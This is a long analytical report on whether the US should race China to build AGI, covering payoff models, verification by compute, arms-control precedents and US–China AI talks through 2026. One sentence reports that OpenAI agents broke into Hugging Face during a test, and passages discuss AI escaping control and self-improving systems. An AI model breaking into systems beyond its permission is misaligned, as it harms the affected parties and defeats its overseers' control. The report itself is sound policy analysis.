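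| | Winner takes 10 | Winner takes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 − 20*p* | 1 − 12*p* |
| Only B builds | −10 | −2 − 8*p* |
| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Always build if *p* is below | 0.45 | about 0.08 |
| Never build if *p* is above | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With the smaller prize, someone who agrees with Ord about the risk should do whatever the other side does, and someone who thinks the risk is above 50% should never build. Grace warned that all her figures were invented and that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of some research. She argued that it is far from obvious that the real situation is an arms race.

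### Does the size of the disaster matter?

The upper threshold in these games is the highest risk of extinction at which a player should build if its rival is certain to build. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the building cost to the prize. It does not depend on the cost of extinction, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger and staying out does not reduce it. If building cost 1 unit, the winner took 10 and extinction cost 1,000, the threshold for building alone would be below 1%, but a player whose rival was certain to build should still join in at any risk up to 90%.

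*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each player can wait or deploy, and safety testing slows a player down. The catastrophe appears in the same form in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision, and the players race as if there were no danger, however large it is. This contradicts the common belief that a bad enough risk would make everyone cautious. The model is also the best formal case for the China objection, because it applies even if Chinese developers are careful and have good values, as long as they keep going.

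The risk of extinction cancels out of a player's choice between building and staying out only if a second builder adds nothing to that risk. Suppose the risk is 30% with one builder and 40% with two, since each then has less time for safety. If extinction is a loss of 100 for each player and the winner takes 10 from the loser, a player who stays out loses 37 on average and a player who joins loses 41. With these payoffs, joining is better only if it adds less than six percentage points to the risk.

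There are good reasons to think a second builder would add some risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes entirely from competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race would also make nuclear war more likely and technical safety research less likely to work. Neither source measures the increase in risk, and six points may be a lot or a little. Anyone who raises the China objection should have some estimate of it.

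### Safety work that helps the other side

Grace went on to a spreadsheet model in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Spending more on capabilities makes a player likelier to reach AGI first, and each player's safety includes a fraction of what the other has spent on it. She picked an example that she thought sounded like a clear case for racing:

- AGI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
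- A mediocre lock-in is worth 5% as much as utopia if it is good and −5% if it is bad. Yours would always be good, and the opponent's has a 5% chance of being bad.
- If the AGI is aligned, you are sure to reach utopia, while the opponent has a 5% chance of ending up with a bad mediocre outcome.
- The opponent spends everything on capabilities. You have a 50% chance of finishing first if you do the same, and no chance if you spend everything on safety.
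- Half of your safety work carries over to the opponent.

In this example the best plan is to go as slowly as possible. Suppose utopia counts as 100 and doom as 0, and the 86% of unaligned cases that avoid doom turn out perfectly. If both sides race with no safety work, the average outcome is a little over 86, whoever wins. If you spend everything on safety, the opponent certainly wins, but it benefits from half your safety work, so its AGI has an even chance of being aligned and the average rises to about 90.5.

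That conclusion depends on how much worse an opponent's victory would be than your own. In Grace's example, if neither side does any safety work, an opponent's victory is worth almost exactly as much as yours. If the opponent's victories were all worth about 9% less than her figures imply, racing at full speed would be better than spending everything on safety. Huang and Gao's use of Western safety research gives some support to her assumption that safety work carries over to the other side, though reading a paper is easier than slowing down to apply it.

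In Grace's second version, players choose how fast to go and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance. She said her models "probably aren't very good" and that the answer is sensitive to many parameters within plausible ranges. She claimed only that they were better than the intuitions behind arms-racing, and she expected improved models to be complicated too. She also conceded that holding back in hope of a peaceful equilibrium may make no sense if the opponent has misjudged the game and is already racing, though it makes more sense if the two sides can talk.

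### A sliver of hope

Grace's friends argued for racing because they saw a "sliver of hope" of surviving unaligned AI, after which their own side would use the future a bit better than its rival would. Grace responded that she would need to work through the argument on paper.

Suppose racing gives your side an even chance of finishing first and holding back gives it none. Suppose also that a future is worth 100 if your side controls a safe AI and 90 if the rival does. Racing then raises the average value of the futures in which people survive from 90 to 95. Racing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of survival by no more than about 5% in relative terms, such as from 90% to about 85% or from 10% to about 9.5%. The table gives the largest fall that would leave racing worthwhile for other values.

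| Worth of a future under the rival (own side = 100) | Racing wins half the time | Racing wins nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Grace's friends were therefore right that a small chance of survival is no objection to racing, because the percentages in the table are the same whether survival is unlikely or nearly certain. But the size of the future does not favour racing either. If racing lowers the chance of survival, it destroys futures just as vast as the ones it improves. Her friends claimed only "a bit better" values, which belong in the top row, where racing has to be almost harmless to be worth doing.

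### Whose values?

The argument for a number much lower than 90 is that an authoritarian state with AGI could make its rule permanent. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, soldiers refused to shoot, or officials stopped obeying. A government with AGI might need few soldiers or officials, and could watch everybody else. China was moving in a worrying direction during these years. Authorities in Xinjiang held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, and used mass surveillance to help choose whom to detain. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. If this kind of Chinese rule became permanent, the loss would last as long as humanity did.

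Even so, the bottom row is hard to defend. More than 1.4 billion people live under the Chinese government, and hardly any of them would prefer that everyone were dead. Armstrong and colleagues considered an enmity above 1, meaning that a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but left it out of their model. A value of 0 or less would make sense only if the future were much worse than present-day China, such as a permanent state that tortured people on a large scale. Some people did fear futures like that, but they would have had to argue that China was especially likely to produce one.

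Others doubted that American control deserved to be the standard. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, says that people in AI treat American superiority as an axiom and asks whether anyone has written a justification. Its practical question is what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AGI loyal to each system. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, also by a non-American, supports the United States over China but asks whether this preference is only selfish, since most of the author's friends and experience are on the American side.

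Rendall and colleagues accepted that it was reasonable to fear the use of superintelligence for coercion and manipulation, but pointed out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. Readers in 2022 had seen a defeated president try to stay in office in January 2021. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 warning to Musk had also concerned an American company.

A sensible reply to these doubts is that America has elections, courts, a free press and rival centres of power, which give it more ways than China has to notice and reverse a mistake. This justifies some preference for an American lead, but only if those institutions would survive the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy and raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control. The 100 in the table should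 therefore stand for America as it would be after a race, possibly with a secret government programme controlling the technology. That may be a less attractive country than the one people had in mind.

A related mistake is to judge racing by whether America would end up better placed than China, rather than by whether another strategy would leave America better off. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes these two questions. America could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than under another strategy, because an arms race can give one country more power over the other while making both worse off.

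The winner's next steps also matter. Rendall and colleagues noted that Aschenbrenner assumed America could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. America would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm, and it would have to care about safety rules itself. They saw little sign that the Trump administration, which was seeking "global AI dominance", cared much about alignment.

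*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Those playing China tended to prioritise aligned AI, at least as diligently as those playing the United States, and participants usually portrayed the companies as less responsible than either country. When China won, Chinese values prevailed. But several careful safety efforts failed near the end because a country that was behind started a conflict to avoid being locked into its adversary's values. The players' behaviour is evidence of how they imagine Chinese leaders would act, not of how those leaders would actually act. But it suggests that fear of lock-in, which Grace's friends gave as a reason to race, could also lead the losing side to attack.

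### Later models of America and China

Simple comparisons of racing and restraint often give America two choices and assume that China will certainly finish first if America holds back. Critics on the forums have objected that this assumes most of the answer, because America might slow down and remain ahead, especially if its lead is large, and China might also slow down if it faces less pressure to race.

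*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not make that assumption. In its game, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A victory by a country that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a victory by one that paused carries none. Pausing lowers a country's chance of winning without reducing it to zero. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares some of the benefits. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be any size.

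On this scale, Grace's original game has a *C* of 0, because extinction is no worse than defeat. The version with the prize cut to 2 has a *C* of 2, because the drop from defeat to extinction is twice the gain from defeat to victory. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to leads of different sizes in a winner-take-all contest. The lead is in the model's units, and the second column shows what it is worth.

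| Lead | Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader's chance if it pauses and the laggard races | Leader should pause even against a racing laggard if *C* is above | Laggard should pause if the leader pauses and *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | 0 | 3.9 |

When a leader has a lead of 0.2 and thinks catastrophe has a *C* of 2, the laggard will race even if the leader pauses, as the China objection predicts. The leader should still pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of winning and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, with only the laggard's victories now dangerous. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". When the countries are level, pausing against a racing rival makes sense only for someone who puts *C* at about 9 or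 more.

In this model, the leader's restraint reduces the total danger, which is the most important difference from the 2025 model in which the catastrophe cancels out. If China was two years behind in 2022, the West's lead was large enough to allow restraint. The case for racing is stronger when the lead is small, so people who raised the objection because they thought China was only months behind were at least consistent.

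Several features of the model favour restraint. A country that "pauses" takes no risk and can still win the race, so pausing in the model is closer to very careful development than to a halt. The game also ends with the first superintelligence, while in reality the loser might build a dangerous one later. Roussel and colleagues admitted the second problem, and added that real governments are not single players and might prefer a middle course between racing and pausing. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three are not independent opinions. Even Roussel and colleagues thought the room for a moratorium was limited at present, though likely to grow as governments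 took the danger more seriously.

Restraint is easier in their model when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination over the losers. Restraint is also easier when there is more uncertainty about who can build superintelligence and whether anyone can. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the *C* at which a country should pause, if it is level with a rival that keeps racing, from about 9 to about 2. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams were safer when they knew less.

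Other researchers have reached different answers by changing their models' inputs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, accounted for the returns countries earn from AI along the way and for their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, found that adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, could create the conditions for cooperation. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy has described a model of competing companies in which, if one credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. The same researchers found that companies may keep racing because their rivals are racing, even after the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative.

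*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes the assumption in the argument about China that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building even if it knows that the other will stop. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather stop if it could be confident that the other would, as in the middle range of Grace's third game. This matters for policy because a promise to stop is worthless without enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want to break it, while in a trust dilemma each side needs only good evidence of what the other is doing.

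Rough equality between the United States and China might make stopping more attractive to both. Lawfare compares them to two runners at a starting line who can agree to cancel the race. If the winner will dominate the loser, a country with an even chance of winning should prefer the status quo unless it likes to gamble. A country that expects to win has less reason to cancel. By that reasoning, the American lead that made a slowdown safer in 2022 also made Washington less likely to want an agreement.

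## Whether an agreement with China was possible

Alexander discussed a deal with China in one short paragraph of an August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post. Countries had made agreements on arms control and climate change, and he wrote that the laws of physics did not technically prevent one on AI, but that it sounded "really hard". He conceded the point ("Okay, fine, you win this one") when people in AI policy asked him whether it was harder than the technical problem of alignment.

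The concession matters because most people working on AI risk worked on alignment, and many of them thought their chances were poor, so a low chance of success could not by itself be their reason for ignoring diplomacy. Grace made a similar complaint. She accepted that slowing AI would be difficult, but it was not at all obvious to her that it was much harder than alignment, which her colleagues worked on with enthusiasm. A treaty would only have bought time, though, and unless the halt was permanent, somebody would still have had to solve alignment. A person could therefore think both problems equally hard and reasonably choose alignment.

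### Grace's two replies

People who raised the China objection usually meant that America should slow down, and would if not for China. Grace pointed out that if this was true, China was in a great position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both countries slow down and America would agree. In that case, the people to persuade were in China, and she thought reaching them might not be impossible.

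In 2022 the American government had no wish to slow AI, whether or not China did the same. The people who wanted a slowdown were a few hundred researchers and their associates, who had no power to accept a Chinese offer. Beijing also had a reason not to make one, because China was two years behind and a freeze on both sides would have kept it there. It would probably have asked for something in return, such as looser limits for itself or a share of the benefits.

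Grace's second reply was that people strategised as though they could affect only the United States. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred had replied, and she found it a lot like dealing with people in America. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Chinese scientists were out of reach, but it is poor evidence about a treaty, because scientists who publish internationally are the easiest people in China to contact and answering an email did not commit them to anything.

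She also doubted that coordination required a treaty. The world coordinates on not eating sand, she wrote, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If every government understood that an AGI would probably kill its makers, each would hold back out of self-interest, and local rules could develop in different places without a central agreement. This argument depends on governments being very pessimistic. A government that put the risk at 10% and expected success to bring world leadership would still want to build, and would stop only if it could be sure that its rival had stopped too. For that, both sides would need to believe in the danger, limit something they can both count, and have a way to check compliance.

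### Shared belief

By 2022 senior Chinese scientists had warned in print about losing control of AI, and the British government had acknowledged the risk in its AI strategy. Neither Washington nor Beijing treated the risk as a reason to negotiate.

Washington came closest to such an agreement on a narrower issue, the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States state clearly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This would not have slowed AI research. The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it saw no reliable way to verify one and expected Russia and China to break their promises.

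### Something to count

Arms control works best on objects that inspectors can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civil nuclear material does not go into bombs, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a weapon. For AI, the best candidate was compute. Algorithms are ideas, and anyone can copy data, but chips are physical objects, and in 2022 very few firms could make good ones. Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, had argued for paying attention to them in a 2021 series of forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*.

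Training GLM-130B, the Chinese model that matched GPT-3, took 768 chips about two months. The estimates that follow are this report's own. With only 100 chips in one room, someone evading a treaty could have trained the same model in about fifteen months, so a ban on models of that size would have been close to unenforceable. A training run a thousand times larger, finished within a year, would have needed about 126,000 such chips drawing some 50 megawatts before cooling, as much as 40,000 American homes use. That would have been hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. A limit on compute would therefore have worked if dangerous AI needed enormous training runs, and in 2022 nobody knew whether it did.

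A fixed limit on compute would also have weakened every year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition had halved every sixteen months since 2012. At that rate, after four years a developer could do under an unchanged cap what had once taken eight times as much compute. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, had the same flaw. It froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads, and both countries went on fitting missiles with multiple warheads.

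Governments did later use compute as a measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times GLM-130B's, and the European Union chose 10²⁵ as the point at which extra duties begin. Both were thresholds for scrutiny, and a company could pass them as often as it liked. (Biden's successor revoked the order.)

China's chips are easiest to count while it buys them abroad, and that is changing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, an agreement will need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well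 as a list of what Nvidia has sold.

### A way to check

An inspector who found a warehouse full of chips would still have to learn what they were being used for, since the same chips can train a new model, run an old one or forecast the weather. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might also be able to steal the model. GPT-3's parameters, for example, take up about 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

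Work on verification had begun by 2022. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage of OpenAI and 58 co-authors examined how developers could prove claims about their systems to outsiders. They recommended, among other things, that a laboratory try measuring the compute used in a single project in great detail, which suggests that verification methods were still at an early stage. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a much more specific scheme. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare a sample of these copies with the developer's records. The scheme appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, too late for the earlier debates, and it still needed a way to find undeclared chips.

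How quickly inspectors had to detect cheating depended on how long a country would need to gain a lead by it. If both countries had frozen their work in 2022, with China two years behind, a secret Chinese project would have taken about two years just to reach the frozen frontier, so the United States could have tolerated inspectors who needed a year to find it, whereas a secret American project would have started at the frontier and moved ahead immediately. China would therefore have wanted much faster checks than the United States needed, which would have required more access to Google and OpenAI than either company was likely to allow.

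### The precedents

The most ambitious precedent was the plan to put atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), historian Waqar Zaidi and GovAI founder Allan Dafoe studied the plan as a guide to governing AI.

An American report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspectors could never be sure whether a plant was making reactor fuel or material for bombs, since the same plant could make both. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country that seized a plant would reveal its intentions at once, giving the others time to respond.

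Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and under his plan America would give up its bombs only in stages, as the system came into force. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, America exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

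Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that a radical plan can win wide support when people are frightened enough, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. They also found that secrecy did harm and that policy was closer to muddling through than to grand strategy.

The Baruch Plan failed largely over timing. The United States wanted to keep its advantage until the Soviet Union had given up its chance of catching up, and an American proposal to China in 2022 would have met the same suspicion. AI was easier in one respect, because nobody had yet built an AGI that would have to be scrapped. There was also no good evidence in 2022 of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, whereas the Soviet Union already had one to build the bomb in 1946.

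Grace preferred to cite nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive achievement. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 2022 nine did. But the 1968 treaty let five countries, including China, keep their weapons, and offered the rest help with civil nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. It shows that governments can forgo a powerful weapon, but it is weaker evidence about whether the two leading rivals will stop. The 1972 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better guide to that, despite its loopholes. The biological weapons treaty of the same year had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it.

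Human cloning is the strongest example of restraint without a treaty. The UN General Assembly failed to agree on a binding ban and in 2005 passed only a declaration, which China voted against. But China forbids cloning babies under its own rules. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace thought that such genetic technology would make a country more competitive, but that countries with quite different cultures had become similarly cautious about it without an agreement.

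The objection to using human cloning as a precedent is that a country that cloned people would gain no advantage over its rivals for twenty years, and perhaps not even then. Grace would answer that an AI nobody can control is worth even less to its owner. The precedent is therefore much more persuasive to people who already expect AGI to escape control than to military leaders who expect it to work.

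### Cooperation before 2023

A few people tried to make cooperation with China easier. In 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse wrote a guide for 80,000 Hours on careers in improving coordination between China and the West. Tse, who had been affiliated with GovAI, then helped edit *AI Governance in 2019*, a collection of short pieces by fifty Chinese and foreign experts that a Shanghai research institute published in 2020. He later founded Concordia AI, which was small in its early years and mainly connected people and ideas in China and the West.

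The most direct study of the subject was *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2020 with Zeng Yi and three others. They argued that misunderstandings undermined trust between East Asia and the West more than real disagreements did, citing foreign reports about China's social credit system as an example. They also thought that two countries could agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it, and didn't need to agree on every area of AI. They recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and planning joint research.

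All of that is sensible, and the paper's authorship was some evidence for it. But it applies better to ethics than to a slowdown. By 2020 the US and Chinese governments understood quite well that both wanted to lead in AI, and better translation would not have removed that obstacle.

Ding, Zwetsloot and Toner had argued against treating all of AI as zero-sum. Ding's 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* examines how rivals have helped each other prevent nuclear accidents and theft by sharing safety technology. In 1962 an American official publicly described the locks that stop anyone from setting off a bomb without a code, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. Simple devices can spread this way, but more complicated systems require engineers from both countries to work together for years, which takes trust. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began such work in the 1990s,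 and it ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying. Alignment methods that fit in a published paper might spread like the locks, but others would need closer contact, which rivals find hard to maintain.

Contact between American and Chinese researchers was limited before 2023. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began unofficial talks in 2019, but these were about military AI, including how to keep it away from nuclear command systems. Other contact consisted of joint papers, conference invitations and personal friendships. Researchers from the two countries had no regular meeting about losing control of advanced AI.

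### What governments agreed after 2022

That gap closed within a year of ChatGPT. In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought Chinese and Western scientists together in England. The organisers included the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The next March the participants met in Beijing, where the academy that had built Wu Dao 2.0 helped host them. They agreed on red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, and asked governments to register training runs above a set level of compute or capability.

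Since these scientists agreed in 2024, some of them could probably have agreed in 2021 if anyone had invited them. But they could not bind their governments, which moved more slowly.

| Date | Occasion | What both governments accepted | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | A shared statement |
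| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | To exchange views | Talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons | A limit on one use |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Talks and warnings |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, humans will take part in major military decisions | An unwritten limit on use |

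None of these would slow AI development. The Lima promise is close to what the American commission had recommended in 2021, so even a modest step that required neither side to give anything up took more than three years. Cooperation also went backwards at times. China did not join the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, and America refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in 2025.

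Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the kind of accident that one of lc's commenters had thought might move both governments to act. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in mid-September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman first complained of "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day he was milder, and spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI getting out of control and of the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), but he did not propose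 a mutual slowdown.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held a first exchange on AI that month as part of their trade talks. They announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American and Chinese texts side by side. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

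Paul Triolo, one of the translators of China's 2017 plan, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even a hotline would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be near the most the two countries could agree on, because China was close enough behind the US to believe it could catch up.

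Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), but gave no details. Bessent's understanding about military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

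Grace's first reply assumed that the United States would slow down if China did, but the Trump administration is not willing to. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and that week the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

China's advisers have been no keener. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, had rejected the American executives' calls at a forum in Hong Kong, saying that "development is paramount". It was unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

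Gao did leave one opening, saying that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The two men disagree about the pace of AI in general, but both would restrict some of the systems that the scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line against in 2024. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, warned that even the leading developers might get no warning that a new model was about to exceed its limits. If he is right, two governments that agreed on Gao's rule could find out too late that someone had broken it, unless they also limited something they could measure beforehand, such as compute.
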